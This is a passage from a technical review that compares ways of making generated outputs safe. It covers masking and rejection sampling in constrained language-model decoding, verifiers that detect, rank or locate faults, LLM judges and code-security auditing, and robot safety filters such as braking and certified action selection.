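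The same thing happens in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked a model to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave 57 percent probability to `matrix_rank`, a name that PyTorch had removed by the version in use, and 19 percent to the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. Masking raised the probability of `matrix_power`, a function that does something else, from 0.2 percent to 58 percent, making it the most likely choice. The mask permitted the token `matrix` because some valid names start with it, but once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask blocked the ending the model strongly favoured. The result passes a check that the function exists, but it computes the wrong thing.

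### Correcting the distortion

Computing H exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings, which is rarely feasible. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate H or do without it.

Li and colleagues let the model revise earlier tokens. When their method finds that `matrix_` leads mostly to forbidden names, it recalculates the probability of having started with `matrix`, which falls from 60 percent to 0.55 percent. It then keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60, or about 1 in 110, and otherwise returns to the beginning and picks another token. On a set of real code that used old function names, this improved accuracy over masking by up to a relative 39 percent. On two general programming benchmarks, the largest gains were 6 to 8 percent.

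Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start with a masked output and revise it repeatedly:

1. Cut the current output at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending under the mask.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one, with a probability that favours outputs the unmasked model finds likely and penalises those that masking produces too often.

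Every version is valid, so the system can stop at any time. In the five-digit example, a simple variant that always rewrites from the start lowers the probability of 00000 from 50 to 27 percent after one round and to about 7 percent after five, compared with a target of 5.9 percent. The method is useful when valid outputs are rare. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for a database program, only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs followed the required grammar.

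Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, return to rejecting whole drafts but exclude invalid prefixes found in earlier drafts from later ones. Suppose the first draft in the five-digit example is 01101. No valid string starts with 01, so the method removes all eight strings that do. The chance that the next draft is valid rises from 17/32 to 17/24, or from 53 to 71 percent, and the 17 valid strings remain equally likely. The method also records other forbidden tokens it finds while drafting, including forbidden alternatives to the tokens in a valid draft.

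Parys and colleagues tested this on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into database queries. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method gave the right result for 57.8 percent of the questions, and masking for 52.5 percent. Their method needed 1.11 drafts per query, while ordinary rejection sampling needed 2.06 and was almost as accurate, at 57.6 percent. The better accuracy therefore comes from keeping the model's own preferences among valid queries, and the memory only saves computation. The memory helps much less when failures have little in common. For example, if a rule requires a particular token in position 20, each failed draft rules out only a tiny share of the other possible drafts.

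Another approach is to learn the correction in advance. Özgü and colleagues collect 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether the output will end up valid. The system multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction, which is an estimate of H. On 14 small grammars, the output was on average four to five times closer to the exact distribution than with masking, measured by relative entropy, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. But on one of four database queries, plain masking was closer to the target. Dang and colleagues instead train a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. For this simpler model, a computer can add up the probabilities of all valid endings if the rules can be written as a finite list of states.

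Some methods do not aim for the exact distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion in return for less computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) changes the generator itself by keeping the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewarding complete outputs, so the model learns to choose well under the mask.

Masking with a perfect correction would give the same distribution as rejection sampling, so local repair and selection would differ only in how much computation they need. If the correction is imperfect, the output still has the right form, but it may be something the model would hardly ever write.

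### Rewriting has no distance function

In **rewriting**, the original generator or a different model receives the faulty output and produces a new version. Unlike projection, which uses a predefined measure of closeness to find the closest output that passes, rewriting has no such measure and no built-in limit on how much the output changes.

A chatbot asked to make the bin-cleaning recipe safe might delete the bleach, start again with baking soda, or add a warning but keep the dangerous mixture. Telling it to change as little as possible makes small edits more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The verifier also has to check the new version, whereas an exact projection onto the certificate's approved set always passes because its result is in that set.

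Projecting text is difficult partly because it is hard to define a useful distance between two texts. Deleting "never" from "never mix bleach and vinegar" changes one word and reverses the advice, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. Krasowski and colleagues make a similar point about robots that choose from a list of separate actions, which may have no sensible distance between them. Projection is possible in some diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, but most chatbots write one token at a time.

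The freedom to change anything is also useful because a rewrite that removes the bleach can remove the later line about rinsing it off, which a minimal edit to the list of ingredients would leave behind. A system can still limit the changes by applying selection to the repaired outputs. It draws several rewrites, discards those that fail the check or change too many lines, and releases one of the rest.

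### A filter that samples 200 actions

Sampling many options doesn't by itself make a method selection. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a robot filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction to avoid a milk box or to grasp the red cube next. In their block-stacking task, it works as follows:

1. The robot's main controller proposes an action, and a learned model called a critic scores its safety. If the score is high enough, the robot executes the action.
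2. Otherwise the filter draws 100 actions from a second policy, which is trained only for safety, and makes 100 copies of the proposal with random noise added.
3. It discards every action that the critic scores too low and executes the remaining one that is closest to the proposal.
4. If none remain, it executes the average action of the safety policy.

In the other two tasks, picking up an object and wiping a table, the filter uses only the 100 noisy copies.

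This is repair, although it resembles best-of-200. None of the 200 actions is a fresh draw from the main controller, and the filter ranks them by how close they are to the action it has just rejected. Tabbara and colleagues describe the method as a quadratic program solved approximately by sampling. In the cart example, noisy copies of +1 could pass the check only beyond the edges of the oil, so with enough noise the cart would go roughly where projection sends it. Drawing 200 new actions from the cart's policy and executing the safe one closest to +1 would be selection, and the cart would pass on the left. Selection wasn't available in the experiments, because the main controllers were hand-written programs with fixed plans and would have proposed the same action again.

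The classification determines which guarantees apply. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, but that bound does not hold for this filter, which can execute actions that the main controller never produces. The filter also lacks a certificate's guarantee, both because its critic is a learned model that can be wrong and because the fallback in step 4 executes an action without requiring it to pass.

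Tabbara and colleagues search for a nearby action because switching abruptly to the safety policy makes the robot jitter. The search performed better overall than executing the first action drawn from that policy, but one step takes about 220 milliseconds. A direct switch takes 43, and the robot's control rate allows only 50.

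## What the verifier must know: detecting, ranking and locating faults

Selection needs a verifier that can rank outputs, and repair needs one that can locate faults, but the score developers often report for a verifier measures detection. **Detecting** means telling unsafe outputs from safe ones in general. **Ranking** means ordering candidates for the same situation by safety. **Locating** means finding the part of an output that makes it unsafe and the direction in which to change it.

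Suppose a classifier has learned that questions about cleaning products often lead to toxic recipes. It gives all eight recipes for the bin cleaner a high danger score and all eight replies to a question about poetry a low one. The classifier is good at detection, but its scores don't help the system pick the one safe recipe. Rejection sampling also fails, because the system either accepts all eight recipes or rejects them all. Another verifier might rank the recipes correctly without identifying the bleach as the problem.

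The control barrier function for the robot hand provides the information needed to detect, rank and locate faults. Its rule shows which motions are too fast, which of them exceed the limit by more, and that the speed towards the person has to fall to 0.2 metres per second. A classifier that returns a single number doesn't show what to change.

### How a high score can hide poor ranking

A common measure of detection is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect verifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

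Suppose a robot chooses its next motion four times, from four candidates each time. The verifier's score depends only on the scene, not on the proposed motion, so all four candidates in each decision get the same score.

| Scene | Safe candidates | Unsafe candidates | Danger score of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One cup nearby | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Crowded table | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
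| Gripper wedged between cups | 0 | 4 | 0.9 |

The 8 unsafe and 8 safe candidates form 64 pairs. The verifier orders 57 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and it ties on 6, so its pooled AUROC is (57 + 3)/64 = 0.94. But its within-decision AUROC is 0.5, because only the two middle scenes contain both safe and unsafe candidates, and every pair within them is a tie. Excluding the first and last scenes, where the choice makes no difference, lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.75.

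*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives the general formula. If a verifier sees only what the examples in a group have in common, each pair from that group adds exactly one half, whatever scores the verifier assigns.

The gap between pooled and within-group scores isn't always large. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, studied a model that predicts death after brain injury, using patients from 35 medical centres. They argue that when doctors decide whom to treat within a centre, the model has to order patients from that centre correctly. A measure closely related to AUROC was 0.80 across all patients and averaged 0.77 within centres. A model with a high pooled score may therefore rank cases within a group well or not at all.

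### Sixteen motions and an exact simulator

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured detection and ranking separately for robots. Three vision-language-action policies carried out tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. An episode counted as unsafe if the arm moved an object not involved in the task by more than 5 millimetres, exerted a force above 200 newtons, collided with itself or tilted a carried object too far. On LIBERO-10, one of the benchmark's task suites, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 88 percent of episodes, but only 70.5 percent were free of violations.

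The policy plans half a second of motion, and the robot executes half of that before the policy plans again. At each decision, Bolla's filter works as follows:

1. It saves the exact state of the simulator and simulates the policy's first proposal. If the proposal breaks no rule, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 more candidates, and the robot executes the one with the fewest violations.
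3. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also simulates two fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 centimetres, and the other also moves it away from the nearest uninvolved object. The robot executes one of them if it has fewer predicted violations.

No verifier could predict better for these candidates than the simulator itself. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across seven combinations of policy and task suite, including a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, it rose from 70.5 to 94 percent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 percent. The filter was much too slow for a real robot, taking 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first proposal was unsafe.

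Bolla then tested whether learned critics could judge the candidates. Five critics received the proposed motion with object positions, camera images or the policy's internal features, and a sixth received only the current state. The critics trained on 46,202 decisions, each with simulator labels for all 16 candidates. On new layouts, the five reached pooled AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.864. The critic that received only the state also scored 0.864, so the pooled score mostly reflected how dangerous the state was. When comparing candidates within a single decision, the five scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

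When the first proposal was unsafe but another candidate was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random choice.

One possible reason is a shortage of useful examples. Only 1,641 of the training decisions, under 4 percent, had both safe and unsafe candidates, and a critic can learn to rank only from those. Giving them more weight didn't measurably help. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had more success with a related idea in *DiVeR*. They gave a training state more weight when the policy's candidates there differed strongly. On simulated household tasks, π0.5 succeeded 43.1 percent of the time with a single draw and 44.1 percent with a random choice among 16 candidates. Choosing with a verifier trained with equal weights raised this to 50.6 percent, and choosing with the weighted verifier raised it to 54.7 percent. But Park and colleagues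 measured task success, not safety, and Bolla did not test their method.

Ranking also needs more precise knowledge of the scene than detection does. When the object positions Bolla gave the simulator had a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the simulator still detected unsafe first proposals with an AUROC of 0.95. But it picked a safe alternative only 61 percent of the time, down from 100 percent (chance was 28 percent). This is probably because detection only requires knowing that the gripper will pass very close to a cup, while ranking depends on which of several similar paths touches it.

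In complete episodes, a median position error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 percent of the safety gain on the LIBERO-Spatial suite and 34 percent on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurred because the wrong positions sometimes made the filter register an object as already displaced, so it could no longer flag a new displacement. Without that effect, the losses were 39 and 21 percent.

A low median error can also be misleading. One camera-based estimator had a median error of 0.56 millimetres on objects not involved in the task, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres, and it was less accurate on the objects the task involved. Using its estimates preserved 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than using positions with random errors of a similar median.

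### How much of the gain came from selection

Even an exact verifier can rank only the candidates that the policy proposes. At 43 percent of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions with an unsafe first proposal, none of 64 candidates was safe. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 produced a safe one at only a quarter of the decisions where the first 16 were all unsafe. At many of these decisions, the fraction of the policy's proposals that were safe must have been close to zero.

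Bolla also ran the two parts of the filter separately for π0.5. One version ranked candidates but had no fallback motions. The other tried the two fallback motions as soon as the first proposal failed, without checking any other candidates.

| Version of the filter | Safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain on LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallbacks only | about 10.7 | about 20.0 |
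| Ranking only | about 5.7 | about 14.0 |

Ranking made episodes safer, but judging by these totals, a small lift of the gripper would have rescued most of the same episodes without any selection. Ranking may still preserve more of the task, since success on LIBERO-10 fell by 7 points with fallbacks alone and by 5 with the full filter. The fallbacks also relied on the exact simulator to predict whether a lift was safer than the proposal in each state. Bolla did not repeat this comparison with the other two policies.

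A further test compared selection with repair at 171 decisions where all 64 candidates had failed. Small edits to the first proposal produced a safe motion 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for 64 more draws. With an exact simulator, the system doesn't need to locate the fault, because it can try edits until one passes. A weaker verifier would have to tell apart very similar versions of one motion, and the learned critics did poorly at a task much like that. Replacing the fallbacks with edits did not make complete episodes safer. The filter was already at 93 percent, and the difference was −1 point, with an uncertainty interval from −4 to 2.

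### Judges of text

Language-model judges can have the same weakness. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The correlation between its scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. For selection, Landesberg recommends measuring the **recovery rate**:

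```
(quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice)
/ (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)
```

When GPT-5 scored answers separately, it recovered 21 percent of the possible gain. Ties explain much of the low recovery, because two answers to the same prompt got identical scores about two-thirds of the time. With only two answers to choose from, having the judge compare them directly raised recovery to 61 percent. In a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for compute, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. The choice of judge also matters. GPT-5.2 recovered 69 percent on a sample of 500 prompts.

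Those ratings concern general quality. A safety verifier can also mistake a harmful request for a harmful answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that a harmful prompt can lead safeguard models to flag a response without properly analysing its content. This error would be serious on the data in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), where at least 93 percent of seven models' responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

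Some classifiers do use the answer. *SafeRI* (2026) describes one that separated safe from unsafe answers to identical prompts with 88.5 percent precision and 92 percent recall. In each pair, one answer refused or redirected the request and the other showed willingness to comply. Such pairs are probably easier to tell apart than two helpful cleaning recipes, only one of which mixes bleach with vinegar.

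Conversely, a verifier that ranks answers to one prompt well may be worse at comparing answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained versions of a reward model with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The version without it was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, but worse at picking good answers from a pool that covered many prompts. Such a model is good enough for best-of-n, but not for a system that applies the same pass mark to every request.

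### Choosing a program and finding its flaw

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, tested ranking and locating on the same code. They assembled 899 programming tasks, mostly in Python, with both functional and security tests: 819 from the SecCodePLT benchmark, 64 from CWEval and 16 of their own. Twelve models wrote several solutions per task. Of the 38,774 programs that passed their functional tests, 14,495 (37 percent) failed a security test.

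The task explained 57 percent of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained 6 percent. The type of weakness a task tested was enough on its own to detect insecure programs with an AUROC of 0.77, so, as with the robots, a verifier could get a respectable detection score without reading the candidate.

SPLASH compares two reviews of the same program by a second model, the auditor:

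1. Remove the comments, since a comment may claim a protection that the code lacks.
2. Instruct the auditor to review the program for security and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
3. Instead of letting the auditor write, record the probability it gives to each token of the existing program, as if it were copying the program out.
4. Repeat this with an instruction to review for readability and style.
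5. Subtract the two logarithms to get the **audit pressure** of each token:

```
log P(token | style review) − log P(token | security review)
```

One program in the study passed a user's formula to Python's `eval`, which executes whatever code it receives. After the word `eval`, the auditor gave the program's next token a probability of 51 percent in the style review but under 1 percent in the security review, where a call to a safer parser was more likely. The audit pressure there was therefore above 3.9. If the flaw is a missing check, the pressure appears where the auditor would have started writing the check.

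The pressure of a statement is the sum over its tokens, with negative values set to zero. To locate the flaw, SPLASH picks the statement with the highest pressure. To choose among programs, it picks the one whose highest-pressure statement has the lowest pressure. Summing over whole programs would penalise long programs, which are often the secure ones because they contain extra checks.

If the security review leads to the same edits as the style review, plus security edits that occur independently, then a statement's pressure is exactly −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the security fix starts in that statement, given that it hasn't started earlier. A pressure of 0.69 corresponds to p = 0.5.

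Choosing among up to six working candidates, SPLASH picked a secure program in 74 percent of the batches that contained both secure and insecure ones, compared with 54 percent for a random choice. But asking the same auditor whether each program contained a vulnerability, and using the probability it assigned to "yes", also gave 74 percent. SPLASH is useful mainly because it also locates the flaw. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58 percent of 4,091 insecure programs and among the top three in 85 percent. A random order would put it first in 9 percent.

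On a smaller sample, Rahman and colleagues compared SPLASH with GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge:

| Verifier | Chose a secure program | Put the vulnerable statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53% | 8% |
| Auditor's yes-or-no answer | 75% | Gives no location |
| Audit pressure | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 70% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was better at locating flawed lines and apparently worse at choosing between programs, although the uncertainty intervals for choosing overlap. A judge that identifies flawed lines without rating their severity gives little basis for comparing two flawed programs. A verifier that is better for repair may therefore not be better for selection.

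For 86 percent of the insecure working programs, selection had no secure alternative to choose, because every other working sample from the same model, task and temperature was insecure too. Repair could help with those programs, but the flaw is harder to find in longer programs. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 98 percent of programs with 3 to 6 statements and in 29 percent of those with 36 or more.

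The labels may somewhat inflate the locating results, because a statement counted as vulnerable only if a static analyser had flagged it, and analysers often fail to detect missing checks. A second test avoided this problem by using 808 insecure programs, each paired with its corrected version. In 77 percent of the pairs, the line SPLASH ranked first was one that the correction had changed, compared with 27 percent for a random order.

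### From a location to a repair

Rahman and colleagues did not try to fix the programs, so their results don't show how often locating a fault correctly leads to a correct repair. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, using PaLM 2, an early Google language model. They took its step-by-step solutions to logic and arithmetic puzzles, cut each one off just before its first mistake and had the model continue from there. On puzzles about shuffled objects, this corrected 44 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 percent when the model restarted from a random step.

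The procedure also turned about 7 percent of the right answers into wrong ones, because some solutions contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Accuracy rises from 50 to 68.6 percent if half the original answers are right, but falls from 99 to 92.8 percent if nearly all of them are. Models have improved a lot since then, but the same arithmetic applies to any repair that sometimes damages good outputs.

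Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate verifiers by replacing some of the true error locations with random ones. On most of the puzzles, repair corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it damaged of the right ones once the location was correct about 60 to 70 percent of the time. The best model they tested found the right location 53 percent of the time.

### What to measure before adopting either method

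For selection, a developer should draw batches from the real generator in the situations it will face and label every candidate as safe or unsafe. This shows how many batches contain a safe candidate and how many contain both kinds. The verifier's choice affects safety only in the mixed batches, so a better verifier will add little if these are rare.

In the mixed batches, the developer should count how often the verifier picks a safe candidate and compare that rate with the rate for random choice. Even a within-decision AUROC doesn't determine how often the verifier's pick is safe. Rahman and colleagues prove that if A is the AUROC for a task and a batch has one safe candidate and b unsafe ones, the chance of picking the safe one is between A^b and A, provided that scores are independent and never tie. With A = 0.9 and seven unsafe candidates, that chance could be anywhere from 48 to 90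 percent.

The recovery rate makes verifiers easier to compare across fields. It was 21 percent for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, about 28 percent for Bolla's best critic and 46 percent for SPLASH. The test candidates have to be as similar to each other as those in real use. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the same judge's rate rose to 67 percent. Given Bolla's results, verifiers should also be compared with a system that skips ranking and goes straight to its fallback.

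A developer evaluating repair needs to know what share of unsafe outputs become safe and what share of good outputs the repair damages. The developer can run the repair three times, giving it the true location of each fault, then the verifier's location, then a random one. If the true location works much better than the verifier's, a verifier that locates faults more accurately would help. If the true location works no better than a random one, the weakness is in the model that makes the repair.

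## Coherence in robot control: edited and selected actions

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still fail at its task. If an arm swerves around a person's hand, it may reach a position that its control policy never encountered in training and from which the policy may not produce a useful next motion. In robot control, coherence means staying in situations from which the policy can still finish its task. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) formalizes this as a region of states from which a policy always achieves its maximum task success.

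The case that repair damages coherence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Policies trained by imitation fail in situations unlike their demonstrations.
2. Edited actions lead the robot into such situations.
3. Edits therefore cost task success.

### Do edits cost task success?

There is good evidence that editing a robot's actions can put it in positions its policy handles badly. Imitation-trained policies copy recorded demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from an unusual position. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a filter based on a control barrier function to the policy π0.5. The filter sometimes pushed the arm to heights rare in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to the task.

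Training can make the states that edits produce familiar to the policy. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy with the filter on, so the policy learns to continue from those states. This doesn't help when a new safety rule is added after training and retraining is impractical.

The second premise is too broad, because an edit of a few millimetres usually leaves the robot in states similar to those the policy was trained on, and some edits return it to such states. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) learns the region from which a policy can complete its task and uses a recovery filter to steer the robot back there.

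The conclusion also doesn't account for what would have happened without the edit. Hu and colleagues tested their filter on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that puts everyday objects in the robot's way. With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent, and task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Collisions had been causing tasks to fail, for example when the arm knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target.

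Long tasks were an exception, with success falling from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. That may be because a long task leaves more chances for an edit to disrupt the policy. But the filter doesn't always reduce success on long tasks. In a simpler setting where the arm didn't rotate its hand, it raised success on them from 35.8 to 43.8 percent.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds route planning to the repair. The method checks whether the policy's next few motions run into an obstacle. If so, it picks a route around the left or right side that rejoins the original path. The quadratic program then looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition and is close to both the policy's proposal and the route. The method succeeded without a collision in 49.7 percent of episodes, only slightly more than the 47.2 percent for the filter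 of Hu and colleagues. With about 320 episodes per method, chance could explain that difference.

Another option is to apply the barrier condition while the policy is still generating its motion. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this approach achieved 82.8 percent collision avoidance and 81.6 percent task success on SafeLIBERO, better than filtering one action at a time.

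### Braking along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter that changes the robot's speed but not its route. This **path-consistent filtering** works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a chunk, and a planner computes the fastest smooth motion through its positions.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter considers a short continuation of this motion followed by braking along the same path. It computes everywhere the robot and nearby moving objects could be during that time.
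3. If no unsafe contact is possible, the robot continues. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

A strict setting requires the robot to be stationary whenever contact is possible. A looser one permits contact if the robot's energy is too low to cause pain or injury. On the real robot, the policy received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down did not by itself create an unfamiliar input.

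Römer and colleagues compared this filter with a barrier-function filter on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved around the table during each task. The results table gives task success over 100 runs per task.

| Controller | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, unsafe | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| New controller, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
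| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Braking, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking barely lowered the score. With braking, the robot scored about 20 points lower than with the original controller, but that gap was already there with the filter off. It probably comes from small errors in converting hand positions to joint angles. A repair can therefore keep the robot in familiar states if it changes only the speed.

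The barrier filter's collapse is harder to interpret, because Römer and colleagues' own filter also did worse when they applied it to one action at a time instead of a whole chunk. Its average success fell to between 41 and 44 percent. Some of the barrier filter's failures may therefore have come from how it executed the chunks rather than from leaving the path.

Braking also outperformed the barrier filter on a real arm sorting blocks beside a person. Over 30 runs, the robot succeeded 80 percent of the time with braking and 43 percent with the filter. Recorded hand positions show that the filter often pushed the arm outside the area that the demonstrations covered.

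These results look very different from the gains that Hu and colleagues found with a barrier function, probably in part because the obstacles differ. In SafeLIBERO, the arm has to get past ordinary objects once, while the moving ball could repeatedly push the arm off its path.

Braking works best when the obstacle will move away. If someone leaves a box in the robot's path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there. In the one-dimensional example, the cart would wait in front of the oil. Römer and colleagues leave such fixed obstacles to future work on replanning.

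### Sample, certify, rank, fall back

Selection can look for another route without editing the motion. Moroncelli and Roveda call their controller CAST, for Certified Action Selection at Test time. It uses diffusion policies, which turn random noise into action chunks, so different noise produces different candidates. At each decision, CAST works as follows:

1. It samples eight chunks from the policy in one batch.
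2. It predicts where each chunk would take the robot and where any moving obstacle will be. A chunk passes if the predicted clearance is larger than the margins for prediction error. In some versions, the check also covers a braking or holding motion after the chunk.
3. It ranks the chunks that passed with a critic and executes the highest-scoring one. The critic is a group of five small networks that learned to predict task success from the policy's earlier runs.
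4. If no chunk passes, it falls back on editing a sample with a filter or on a backup motion such as braking.

In one set of tests, a simulated arm had to deliver a can under safety rules that the policy had not been trained on. The effort budget limits the average squared size of the arm's commands. The table gives joint success, the share of 200 episodes in which the robot finished the task without breaking the rule.

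| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Effort budget | Ceiling and wall | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34% | 28% | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| Filter | 61% | 49% | 37% | 47% | 53% |
| First chunk that passes, no critic | 60% | 53% | 39% | 47% | 49% |
| Rank first, then filter | 89% | 81% | 46% | 72% | 86% |
| CAST | 89% | 85% | 70% | 79% | 86% |

CAST did much better than the filter, but executing the first safe chunk without using a critic did not. If edits had been the main cause of failure, this should have helped too. The critic supplied most of CAST's gain, and shuffling its scores removed that gain.

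With no safety rule, the policy delivered the can only 56 percent of the time, and choosing the best of eight chunks with the critic raised this to 91 percent. On an easier lifting task, every method that used the safety check succeeded 94 to 97 percent of the time, so CAST had little room to improve the success rate.

A critic doesn't always help this much. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), using a learned value score to choose among 16 complete chunks gave 51.6 percent success, compared with 50.2 percent for a random choice and 59.4 percent for the best possible choice.

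### Why the order matters

A system that ranks first picks the action chunk its critic scores highest, then edits it until it passes the safety check. The critic never scores the edited motion, so a large edit can destroy what made the chunk good. CAST avoids this by checking chunks for safety before ranking them.

The effort budget shows this clearly, because a system can meet it by scaling down every command in a chunk. A slightly weaker motion may still work, but a much weaker one may never carry the can to its destination. Moroncelli and Roveda varied the budget on the can task:

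| Effort budget | Scale the policy's own chunk | Rank first, then scale | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 26% | 16% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 43% | 71% |
| 0.40 | 51% | 77% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 87% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.15, certifying first succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for ranking first. At 0.60, the edits were small and the order hardly mattered. At 0.25, the gap between the two orders was large with eight candidates but fairly small with two or four.

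When the edit is a small detour, ranking first works at least as well. On six new arrangements of obstacles and pillars in the can task, both orders succeeded 88 percent of the time. On the nut task with effort budgets, ranking first was 4 points better. Ranking first can choose from all eight chunks, while CAST rules out a good chunk that needs only a slight correction.

Edits are riskier for machines that have to keep their balance than for robot arms, which can slow down along their path. Moroncelli and Roveda also simulated a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, flying past a no-fly zone. The filter always kept it out of the zone but crashed it in 56 percent of episodes, because a change in thrust affects the rest of the flight. With less thrust, for example, a quadrotor sinks. A simulated humanoid fell in 74 percent of episodes when a filter scaled down its torques to meet an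 effort budget.

Avoiding the edit sometimes helped even without a critic. At one energy budget for the quadrotor, executing the first chunk that passed succeeded in 77 percent of episodes, compared with 59 percent for scaling and 97 percent for CAST. But at the tightest budget, almost no chunk passed, and CAST never succeeded, while scaling succeeded in 17 percent of episodes.

### Safe now, stuck later

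A chunk can pass the safety check and still lead to a dead end. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that two small safe actions can lead to different outcomes, and that an action between them may be safe but make no progress towards the goal.

Moroncelli and Roveda tested this with a simulated wheeled robot whose policy had learned to pass an obstacle on either side. They blocked one side with a keep-out zone. If the robot had already started towards that side, only chunks that braked passed the check, so the robot stopped short of its goal. This happened in 15 percent of episodes with CAST and about 20 percent with the filter.

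Ranking first and then filtering succeeded 86 percent of the time here, compared with 81 percent for CAST, because the edit let the robot slide along the edge of the zone. A repair can therefore free a robot when none of the policy's own safe motions would.

To avoid such dead ends, CAST can check each candidate's **viability**, the probability that the policy will keep producing safe candidates after it. More exactly, it is the probability that a simple controller, which takes the first safe candidate from each small batch, finds one at each of the next L decisions or reaches the goal first. Viability depends on the policy as well as the surroundings. A robot may be physically able to drive around the zone even if its policy would never generate that route.

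The extended controller simulates four continuations from each safe candidate. It executes the candidate with the highest critic score among those with at least half of their continuations still viable. If no candidate meets that threshold, it picks the most viable one.

| Method | Wheeled robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 72% | 44% |
| CAST | 81% | 68% |
| Rank first, then filter | 86% | 69% |
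| CAST with simulated viability | 99% | 93% |
| CAST with learned viability | 95% | 98% |
| CAST with a critic trained on such zones | 98% | 100% |

The lookahead has to be long enough. For the wheeled robot, checking one, two or four decisions ahead gave 80 to 83 percent success, about the same as no check. Checking eight decisions ahead (3.2 seconds) gave 99 percent. The robot needs that long to commit to one side, so a shorter lookahead ends before the dead end appears.

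Simulation takes 10 to 50 times as long per decision as plain CAST. The learned version avoids this delay by using a network that adds almost no computing time. The network is trained on logs of the simple controller, where a chunk counts as viable if a safe candidate was available at each of the next L decisions and nothing else failed.

Training the critic on examples of blocked routes also solved the problem. Ranking first then worked as well as certifying first on both machines, because the critic's top-ranked chunk usually took the open route and needed little editing.

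Checking viability can also make a robot too cautious. On the can task, it lowered success from 88 to 77 percent with pillars and from 64 to 43 percent with an effort budget of 0.20. In both cases, CAST's choices already left the robot able to continue, and keeping more options open slowed its progress.

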